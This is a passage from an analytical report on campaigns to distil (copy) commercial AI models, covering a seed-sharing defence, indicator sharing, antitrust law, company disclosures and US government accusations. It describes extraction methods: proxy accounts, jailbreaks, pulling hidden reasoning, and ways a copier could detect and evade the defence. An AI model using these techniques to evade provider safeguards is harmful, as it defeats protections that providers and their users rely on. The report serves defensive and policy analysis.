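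| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

The defence cut the student models' gains by between a fifth and almost half. This is useful, given that it doesn't alter the quality of anyone's answers, but every student still improved a great deal.

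The test probably favoured LADS. It used 7,500 questions in ten wordings each. Different wordings of one question are easy to put in the same bucket, and with the same seed they are likely to get similar answers. A copier with 75,000 different questions would probably lose less. The researchers also switched off the teacher's reasoning mode, so the test doesn't show how LADS affects a student trained on reasoning traces.

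In an experiment with images, the quality of the student's output depended heavily on how strongly the accounts were linked. Diao and colleagues collected a million images through 50 simulated accounts and measured how far the student's images differed from real ones, with a lower score being better. The score was 8.5 with ordinary sampling. It rose slightly, to 9.2, when the accounts shared 70% of the randomness and the sorting was 70% reliable, and to 29.8 with complete sharing and perfect sorting.

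A copier could detect LADS by opening two accounts and sending each the same first question. Two long, identical answers would reveal it. The copier could then send all questions on one subject through a single account, where every seed is new, which would make the answers independent again. But an account that asks thousands of questions about geometry is much easier to find. Rewording questions so that they fall into different buckets would also help, though the buckets are secret.

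LADS affects some innocent customers. A university team might ask one question from 20 accounts to measure how much a model's answers vary, and would find far less variation than there really is. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer such teams separate access without the shared seeds. Teams would have to know about the defence to ask for this, so a provider that kept LADS secret could cause errors in published research.

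### Sharing indicators with rivals and cloud providers

Copiers who lose access to one model can move to another, and many use several providers at once. CNAS gives the example of a campaign that queries one OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each of which sees only part of the campaign. Amazon promises its cloud customers that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers", so a developer may not see the prompts sent to its model through Amazon. This promise protects honest customers' secrets, but it also helps hide copying.

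Companies exchange indicators of copying campaigns. Anthropic shares them with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Johnson reports that after the July campaign to copy its models, OpenAI passed information to groups including the Frontier Model Forum and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness. The Forum had already published a common list of copying methods on 23 February, which helps investigators at different companies tell whether they are describing the same method.

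CNAS noted in June that xAI was not a member of the forum, and suggested that routing services such as OpenRouter should also take part, since they know which customer sent each request. It also proposed a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts give the same hash, but it is hard to recover the text from the hash, so two companies could discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

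Changing one word of a prompt completely changes its hash, so companies would have to hash short pieces of each prompt to recognise a template with small variations. Very short pieces are less private, because someone can hash likely phrases and look for a match.

When providers share indicators of a campaign, such as network addresses, they can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a travel company to a campaign and shares its address with two others, the company could lose access to all three providers' models within a week. If it then successfully appeals to the first provider, the other two might not hear about it. Sharing would be safer if each indicator included a confidence level and an expiry date, especially when it is a reseller's address that thousands of people use.

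### Handling labels

A company that shares an indicator wants to control who sees it next. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that mark how widely recipients may share information.

| Label | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, and clients of the organisation who need it |
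| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. If OpenAI gave Google a relay's address under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, Google could search its own logs for the address but could not warn its cloud customers about it. The labels are a convention and are not legally binding. A company that ignores them mainly risks that others will stop sharing information with it.

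### Antitrust law and the threat-sharing act

Companies are cautious about such exchanges because antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between competitors. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with the companies they accuse. Sending a rival a suspicious network address is fairly easy to defend if each company then decides for itself how to respond, but an agreement among all three to refuse service to a particular competitor could look like an illegal boycott.

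In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They reasoned that such information is technical and limited and does not include prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures.

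The Act may not cover distillation. CNAS says that copying campaigns do not fit easily into laws written for malware and break-ins, because the copiers misuse a commercial service. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A technique for decrypting hidden reasoning has a good chance of qualifying because it defeats a security control, but a list of accounts that asked too many mathematics questions is much less likely to qualify. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue guidance specifically on distillation.

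In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on the 11th. It had lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and a temporary funding bill kept it from expiring again at the end of September 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

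If the Act expired, sharing indicators would not become illegal, and the reasoning of the 2014 statement would still apply. But companies would lose the statutory exemption, and their lawyers would probably want to review each exchange more closely. The delay could make the indicators less useful, because a copier can replace an account in minutes.

The Stored Communications Act separately restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property". It is unsettled whether this exception lets a company routinely send data to its competitors. CNAS argues that it should cover network addresses, account details and hashed prompts, which reveal much less than the prompts themselves. Until the authorities confirm this, a company can safely describe a campaign's method to its rivals but takes a legal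 risk if it sends them the customers' records.

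## What companies publish and whom they name

Public accounts of copying campaigns are usually blog posts or chapters of longer threat reports, written by the company whose model was copied. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published such accounts, but they differ in the names, dates and evidence they include. Anthropic named seven companies, OpenAI named one, and Google named no one.

### Four disclosures compared

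The table compares Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 12 February 2026, Anthropic's post of 23 February, the distillation chapter of Anthropic's September report, and OpenAI's post of 30 September.

| | Google, February | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect named | None, only "private sector entities" and researchers | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Individuals associated with Moonshot |
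| Scale | Over 100,000 prompts | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | About 190 million exchanges by five of the companies | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users at the peak, 15,000 users in all |
| Dates | None for the campaign | None | Months or number of days for five companies | 1 to 28 July |
| Targets | Reasoning in languages other than English | Reasoning, coding, tool use | Reasoning traces, coding, agents, cyber skills | Hidden reasoning |
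| Evidence | Part of one instruction, breadth of questions | Kinds of evidence, one approximate prompt | Detailed description of each operation | Description of the method, no basis for the attribution |
| Confidence | Not stated | High | High | Attribution covers only a "core cluster" |
| Outcome | Risk lowered in real time, traces protected | Stronger detection and sign-up checks | Campaigns disrupted, but some reasoning extracted | Campaign "fully disrupted", flaw fixed |
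| Indicators released | None for copying | None, shared privately | None for distillation | None, information shared with industry groups |

OpenAI's dates are the most useful to other providers, whose investigators can search their own July logs for the same method. Anthropic's February post gives no such starting point for any of the three campaigns it describes, although Anthropic may have shared the dates privately along with its indicators.

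Anthropic's September report has by far the most detail about what the operators did. For example, Anthropic says Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days while collecting Claude's reasoning. Readers cannot check this figure, though its precision suggests a careful investigation.

Anthropic did publish indicators in other chapters of the same report. For the fake dating apps, it listed only infrastructure that it believed the operators controlled and that would be useful to others. Most addresses in a copying campaign probably wouldn't qualify, because they belong to resellers with many customers or to households whose connections the operators used. Publishing them could lead other companies to block innocent people.

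This doesn't explain why Anthropic published so little of the evidence that ties the accounts to the companies. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to make the evidence available to "everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it listed only the kinds of evidence it had. Readers can judge from that list whether the method was sensible, but not whether Anthropic applied it correctly.

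### Google's unnamed copiers

In the same February report, Google names many of the hacking groups that misused Gemini. It says the Iranian government-backed group APT42 used Gemini to look up official email addresses and invent a suitable persona from a target's biography. UNC2970, a North Korean government-backed group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at security and defence companies.

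Google also describes actors it knows less about. It places UNC795 in China and says the group used Gemini several days a week to fix its code. Google couldn't connect a piece of malware called HONESTCUE to any known group, but it inferred that the developer was probably one person or a small group with modest skills. The samples differed only slightly from one another, and a single account had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.

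Google gives no comparable description of the people who tried to copy Gemini, saying only that the attempts came from researchers and from "private sector entities all over the world". It doesn't say which country the operator of the 100,000-prompt campaign worked from, or whether the operator was a company or a researcher. Android Authority reports that Google declined to name suspects when journalists asked. The same article reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told NBC News that similar cloning attempts could become more common as more businesses build AI systems trained on sensitive data.

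Instead of giving only a category for the operator, Google could have assigned the campaign a number, as it does for hacking groups it hasn't identified. Readers could then see whether a later report describes the same operator, and Google wouldn't have to accuse anyone. Without a number, readers couldn't tell whether 100,000 prompts in February and a similar campaign a year later were the work of one company or two.

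Google says it is sharing a "broad view" of the activity to raise awareness among organisations that build or run their own models. Google Cloud similarly says that it issues these reports to improve collective understanding of how people misuse AI and how to guard against it. These statements explain why Google published a warning, but a warning that named suspects would raise awareness at least as well, so we can only infer why Google left out the names.

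One likely reason is that naming a state hacking group carries little risk for Google. APT42 will not sue, cancel an advertising contract or complain to a regulator. Google was also adding to evidence about the group that security companies have published for years. A business that copied Gemini could sue to protect its reputation, and Google may be the only company with evidence against it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has published three more reports in the series since February. The May report opened with the growing use of AI in hacking operations, the September report is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and the November report led with hackers who deploy teams of autonomous agents. Copying is not the headline subject of any of them. The February report remains the clearest evidence of how Google treats suspected copiers, so it is safer to describe that treatment as a choice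 Google made in one report than as a fixed policy.

Google's staff also speak more openly about copying in general. Johnson reports that experts at Google and at security firms say Chinese companies use black or grey markets to acquire thousands of accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which belong to Google's rivals. These experts identified a country and an industry, but not a specific company.

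### Reasons for withholding or giving names

The companies have explained some of their choices. The table separates the reasons they gave from those that outsiders can only infer.

| Reason | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| **For withholding names** | |
| The attribution is uncertain | Inferred for Google. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related |
| Details would reveal how the company detects copying | OpenAI cited "security reasons" for withholding further information. Inferred as a reason to withhold names |
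| The suspect could sue | Inferred |
| The suspect is a customer or partner | Inferred |
| **For giving names** | |
| Other developers can recognise the activity | Anthropic gave this as a reason for publishing its report |
| Governments and civil society can understand the threat | Anthropic gave this as a reason for publishing its report |
| The public should know about misuse | Anthropic said it had a responsibility to disclose it |
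| Exposure may deter copiers | Inferred |
| The accused can reply | Inferred |

**Uncertainty.** Google counts attempts of any size, including small ones by researchers, so it may have many suspects and little evidence about each. If it named 20 suspects and each attribution was 90% likely to be right, it should expect to accuse two innocent parties, and the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Anthropic reduces this problem by writing only about industrial-scale campaigns, which leave more evidence.

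But uncertainty is a weak reason for complete silence. Google publishes uncertain judgements about hackers. For instance, it has said that some activity was "likely associated" with the Chinese group APT41. It could have used the same wording for a company if it had a good suspect.

A company can usually name a suspect without revealing how it identified them. The difficulty comes when journalists and the accused company ask for proof. OpenAI faced this problem in September, when it named Moonshot's associates but withheld its proof. Google avoided the problem by naming no one.

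**Lawsuits.** A company can sue over a false statement that damages its reputation. In England, the defendant has to prove that the accusation is true. In the United States, a well-known company that sues generally has to prove that the accusation is false and that the accuser knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. An American AI company that investigated carefully would have a strong defence at home, but Google does business almost everywhere and could be sued in a less favourable court. To defend itself, it might also have to produce the logs and methods it wanted to keep secret.

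Contracts create a similar risk, because business agreements often require a cloud company to keep customers' information confidential. A customer who broke the terms of service might lose that protection, depending on the agreement's wording, but would probably deny breaking them.

**Customers and partners.** Anyone who copies Gemini through the API is nominally a Google customer. A large company might also buy advertising or cloud storage from Google, under contracts that could be worth far more than the copied answers. Anthropic has less to lose by accusing Chinese laboratories, because it doesn't sell Claude in China. No published evidence shows that commercial ties influenced Google, though they fit the pattern of naming hackers and withholding the names of businesses.

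Naming a company seems to do little to stop it from trying to copy models. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and all three appear again in its September report. The number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek rose about eightyfold, and the number attributed to Moonshot rose about sevenfold.

Better detection may explain some of this increase, and the campaigns may have lasted for different lengths of time. The three companies might also have copied even more if nobody had named them. Still, a laboratory that feared exposure would hardly have increased its use of Claude so much within months of being exposed. MiniMax's use of a shell company could mean that exposure encourages copiers to hide better, but Anthropic doesn't say when MiniMax set the company up.

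Naming companies is most useful for warning people whose data is at risk. Some of the customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude contained live passwords and internal company documents. If Anthropic had written only about "two AI companies", customers of every AI company would have had some reason to worry, and none would have known whether to change their passwords. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers, so Anthropic's report may have been the only notice they received.

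This reason hardly applies to the campaign against Google. The operator took answers from Gemini, and Google reported no harm to anyone else. Only other AI providers could act on the operator's name, and Google can warn them privately.

Anthropic also withholds names when it sees a reason to. In February it named only the companies, although it had traced accounts to individual staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. In its September chapter on biological research, it describes a scientist working on bird flu only as "a researcher outside the US" and doesn't name the institutions involved. It doesn't name the American laboratory that Zhipu targeted alongside Claude either, which leaves that laboratory to decide what to tell its customers.

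Not naming individual researchers is easy to defend, because a false accusation could end a person's career, while a large company can hire lawyers and publish a denial. This is also a good reason for Google not to name the academics it suspects, but it doesn't apply to the companies it suspects.

### The cost of saying too little

When a company doesn't name a suspect, readers may assume one. Wildeford wrote in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published evidence of systematic campaigns by Chinese AI companies. Anthropic had, but Google's report does not attribute the copying of Gemini to China or any other country, and Google said the companies involved came from all over the world.

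Google says the government-backed groups it tracks from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia misused Gemini for hacking, but it saw none of them attack the model directly. Readers could still conclude that one of these governments tried to copy Gemini, because Google's report covers this misuse in its later chapters, after discussing attempts to copy the model. The confusion is also understandable because the three companies made their disclosures in the same month and two of them accused Chinese laboratories.

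Wildeford's error harms Chinese companies. If a European start-up or an American university sent the 100,000 prompts, readers who trust the essay will blame the wrong country. No Chinese company can clear itself, because Google hasn't accused a specific one. Google could have prevented this by naming the operator's country or saying that it didn't know the country.

The reported scale of the activity also changed as people retold the story. Google described a single campaign. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) attributed the prompts to "one adversarial session", which suggests a single user. Gend's *Gemini Model Extraction Attacks*, a company blog post, describes several "campaigns". One session would be easy to detect and stop, while several campaigns would point to a much larger problem. Google's report doesn't include enough detail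 to tell which description is more accurate.

Google adds to the confusion by calling model extraction "a type of corporate espionage" in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026). The phrase suits a company that secretly copies a rival's product but not a university group that collects answers for a paper, yet Google's full report places researchers and companies in the same category of attackers.

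### The cost of naming without evidence

OpenAI's September post has the opposite weakness. Johnson's article for CyberScoop said in its second line that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for its claim about Moonshot. That can't have helped OpenAI persuade anyone who already doubted it.

The omission is also unfair to the accused. Moonshot can deny the charge, but it can't investigate it without knowing which accounts OpenAI means or what links them to its staff. If the people involved were contractors who acted without permission, Moonshot would need those details to find them.

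OpenAI could have said more without helping the operators much, because Anthropic had already disclosed in a February post that metadata can identify them. That post has gaps, but it states what kind of evidence Anthropic used for each laboratory. A similar statement from OpenAI would have let readers judge whether the link to Moonshot was direct or depended on a shared reseller.

Readers often see even less than the company published, as with Ruberry's headline about a "top Chinese lab". A news report can distinguish between a company and its associates and still be readable. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, refers to operators that Anthropic "linked to Alibaba" and describes their attack as "allegedly" aimed at extracting Claude's capabilities.

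Numbers can also make an accusation more convincing than they should. Piyush Sharma, head of the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that "the goal was clearly replication", given the volume of the 28.8 million interactions that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. He may well be right, but volume alone can't show it, because a reseller serving thousands of busy programmers could reach the same total. Anthropic's later finding that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data is much better evidence of the goal.

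### Telling lawmakers first

Companies sometimes make accusations to Congress before publishing their own accounts. In a February memo to the House Select Committee on China, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of having "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Anthropic wrote to senators about Alibaba in June and published its own account of the Alibaba campaign in September. Most people first learned of the memo and the letter from the press.

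Companies have good reasons to approach lawmakers. Congress can clarify whether competitors may exchange customer records. Lawmakers and their staff can ask privately for details that a company would not put in a blog post. A company can also send a letter during an investigation, before it knows enough to write a technical report.

A letter to lawmakers is much less useful to other AI developers. Senators need to know who did what and how serious it is, while an investigator at another company needs to know what to search for. Anthropic's letter gave the number of exchanges and accounts and the campaign's dates. The September report added details of how Alibaba operated. Other developers could have used these details in June, though Anthropic may have shared them privately.

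The channel also affects how the accusation spreads. Journalists quote the most striking passages, and the accused company may have to respond to a document it hasn't seen. Members of a committee on competition with China are likely to treat an accusation against a Chinese company as evidence for policies they already support, and they can't test it without access to the logs.

Writing to Congress doesn't remove the risk of a defamation suit. In the United States, witnesses in legislative hearings have strong protection against defamation claims, but the writer of an unsolicited letter may have less. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed a libel suit over letters a man had written to the President about a candidate for public office, holding that the constitutional right to petition the government doesn't give complete immunity. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a poor explanation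 for why companies choose to write to Congress.

### The charge that disclosures serve policy aims

In its February disclosure, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. It says the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories, which some observers had taken as proof that the controls don't work, depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips.

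A critic can object that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The laboratories it accuses offer competing models that are free or cheaper than Claude, and tighter controls would slow those laboratories down. Anthropic also uses the accusation and the policy argument to support each other in the same post, and only Anthropic holds the evidence.

The argument has a weak point of its own. Collecting answers takes almost no computing power from the copier, because Claude runs on Anthropic's side. The copier needs chips for the training that follows, and a common approximation gives the number of operations:

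C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of the student's weights used for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. If the 16 million exchanges from February average 2,000 tokens each, D is 32 billion. If the student uses 32 billion weights for each token, C is about 6 × 10²¹. A thousand advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in a little over four hours. The same chips would take about 83 days to train the student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens.

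On these assumptions, a shortage of chips would hardly prevent a laboratory from fine-tuning on Claude's answers. It would make it harder to build a capable student model before the fine-tuning and to run the long reinforcement learning that often follows. Anthropic's claim is therefore more convincing about the whole process of building a competitive model than about distillation. Anthropic also states that Chinese progress depends significantly on copying. Supporting that requires evidence of what the Chinese models could do without the copied data, and the February post includes none.

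None of this shows that the campaigns didn't happen. Anthropic stated its support for export controls openly, so readers can take it into account. Whether DeepSeek's staff ran the accounts is also a separate question from whether export controls are good policy. The September chapter on distillation doesn't mention export controls.

Anthropic also acknowledged in its disclosures that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning had succeeded and that Alibaba had continued after a ban. A company that cared only about its image would have had reason to omit these admissions. They are weaker evidence against the charge that Anthropic was seeking policy changes, because showing that a company can't stop the copying alone also supports the case for government action.

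Google has a different interest, which is to sell security services, and it can do that without naming a suspect. Its February report advises every organisation that offers an AI model to monitor access for signs of copying, and the page it appears on invites readers to request a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence product. Ars Technica described the report as a self-assessment that presents Google as "the victim and the hero", which it said was not unusual for such documents. It also called Google's claim of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

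The choice of cases is harder to defend than the tone. All seven companies Anthropic has named are Chinese, as is the one OpenAI named in September. Google, which names nobody, found copiers around the world. If Musk's testimony is right, copying is also common among American AI companies.

This may be partly because Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation covers only covert campaigns. A Chinese laboratory can't buy Claude openly, so any copying it does is covert. An American or European competitor can open an account in its own name and collect answers more slowly. That would break the same ban on training rival models, but it would fall outside the definition. Anthropic may also have found covert campaigns by Western companies and dealt with them privately. It doesn't say in either of its two disclosures whether it has looked for them.

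## Government accusations and what outsiders can check

US officials took up the companies' accusations in April 2026, and by September three security agencies had publicly named six Chinese companies. The officials published none of the records behind their claims, so outsiders can't retrace how they attributed the campaigns. Outsiders can still compare the dates and numbers in the claims with public facts and examine the models the accused companies have released.

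### From company findings to a White House memo

OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In mid-April the committee published its own investigation, and some of its evidence is easy to check. On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers had copied and modified two request-relaying tools about 11,000 times. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the top listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions. These figures are good evidence of a large grey market, but they do little to show distillation, because most buyers of cheap subscriptions presumably want to use Claude, not train a rival to it.

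On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal departments (numbered NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) to extract capabilities from American models. He promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold those who copy models accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

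Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months before the memo, and The Next Web repeated that figure in its coverage. The government may also have had its own intelligence. But if Kratsios was relying on Anthropic's count, the memo gave the accusation official support without adding independent evidence.

Congress was already considering penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House committee advanced on 22 April. The bill would require assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. IAPS, a policy institute, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memo needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on copiers' access to advanced chips.

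### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and by Moonshot's account only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 performed better overall. A week later, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia servers in Thailand, Quartz reported. The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government could sanction foreign models that steal from American companies.

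CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* pointed out that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew any of this. A single provider would see only the part of such a platform that sent requests to its own model, so the description suggests a source inside Moonshot or records from several providers. Anthropic's September report made the accusation more plausible by attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. But if the government learned of the campaign from Anthropic, both accusations depend on the same logs and should count as one piece of evidence.

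### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Their most ambitious claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development, which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

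The scale of the copying alone can't support that inference. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so five billion copied tokens would be about 0.03% of the total. A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a great deal, as the s1 project showed. But calling distillation the core of a company's work requires knowing how good its models would be without it.

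The advisory's details are more informative than its general claims. The agencies list the American models each company copied and the skills it wanted. They say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun spread its sessions across pools of employee accounts. The agencies also describe four tactics they could not find in MITRE ATLAS, a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems: evading regional and subscription limits, routing all requests through central software, automatically removing metadata, and choosing the cheapest route for each request.

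Some of the agencies' claims repeat what Anthropic published in February, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Neither Anthropic's two disclosures nor OpenAI's September post names StepFun, so the agencies must have had another source for that case, perhaps intelligence or a company's private report. Readers can't tell which claims the agencies confirmed independently. SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

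The agencies call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The Next Web called this the advisory's sharpest line, because the low figure had persuaded investors that a frontier model could be cheap. DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour, and had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

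DeepSeek itself would probably have paid little for the data. It fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples. Even if American models had generated all of them at five cents each, the total would have been $75,000, or about 1.3% of the published figure. The objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent to build the models that generated the answers, but developers don't include competitors' research in their own training costs.

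The agencies recommend that AI companies look for unusual prompts, accounts and usage, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with other providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. According to SecureWorld, the altered answers could have shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the change, but not suspected copiers. This exception works only if a provider can tell an evaluator from a copier, which it often can't do from the traffic. The agencies don't specify who would organise the intelligence sharing or what legal protection companies would have.

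Anthropic's September report accused all six companies except StepFun, and also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime. Three weeks after the advisory, OpenAI published its accusation against people associated with Moonshot. In November, Reuters reviewed how Chinese developers use American models' answers to train smaller systems. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) stresses that it remains uncertain how common the practice is and how much it affects the technology race. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) says that what appears to be the same investigation covered more than 300 documents.

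An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that military researchers had trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Outsiders can check this kind of evidence because the researchers describe their own work. Such evidence doesn't show what Moonshot or DeepSeek did, though, and a researcher could have taken the answers from a public dataset without prompting the models.

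### DeepSeek and the release dates

The agencies say that DeepSeek copied twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Anyone can check these dates against the companies' release announcements. The original V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, both before eight of the twelve American models were released.

DeepSeek later released several new versions under the same names. The table shows the first DeepSeek version that came out after each American model, and how long DeepSeek would have had to use that model's answers.

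| American model | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 6 to 8 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
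| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 16 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 14 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, 29 September 2025 | Same day |

The table leaves out GPT-4, released in 2023, and "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the exact names of any OpenAI product. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

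Most of the timing conflict disappears with later versions of DeepSeek's models. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the March version of V3, and Gemini's previews to the May version of R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 in the last two weeks before V3.1, or with more time for V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025. V3.2 is also the first version that could have been trained on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

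But if the agencies meant to include V3.2, their dates are wrong. DeepSeek could not have copied Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic released it at the end of September. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 fit only if "mid-2025" extends into August. The agencies most likely combined evidence from a longer period and gave the wrong end date. Apart from the dates, the copying may well have happened as they describe.

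The advisory's lists for three other companies vary in accuracy:

- **MiniMax.** The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model. M2 came out on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. The claim could be true of M2.1, which followed in December.
- **Moonshot.** CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models in the list for Moonshot. The list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits almost any use.
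- **StepFun.** The agencies say that StepFun copied models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 between late 2025 and early 2026. These dates fit, since Opus 4.5 came out in November and GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

These mistakes don't clear any company, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against a calendar before publication. That is a reason for caution about the claims that outsiders can't check.

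### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied to Kratsios on X that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Fable was in use earlier than that. In late June, The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the US government had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 less than two weeks before, and that Anthropic had disabled the model to comply. The model must therefore have been in use by about mid-June, a month before K3's launch. The shutdown would have interrupted any copying, so the time available for it was less than a month but more than Xian's two weeks.

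Two weeks would be far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but fine-tuning is much faster. Suppose Moonshot collected a million answers from Fable, each 10,000 tokens long, and K3 uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which a thousand advanced chips could complete in a little over four hours. Collecting the answers would have taken about four days at Moonshot's average of 250,000 exchanges with Claude a day. Moonshot would also have needed time to prepare the data and test the result, so the schedule would have been tight but possible.

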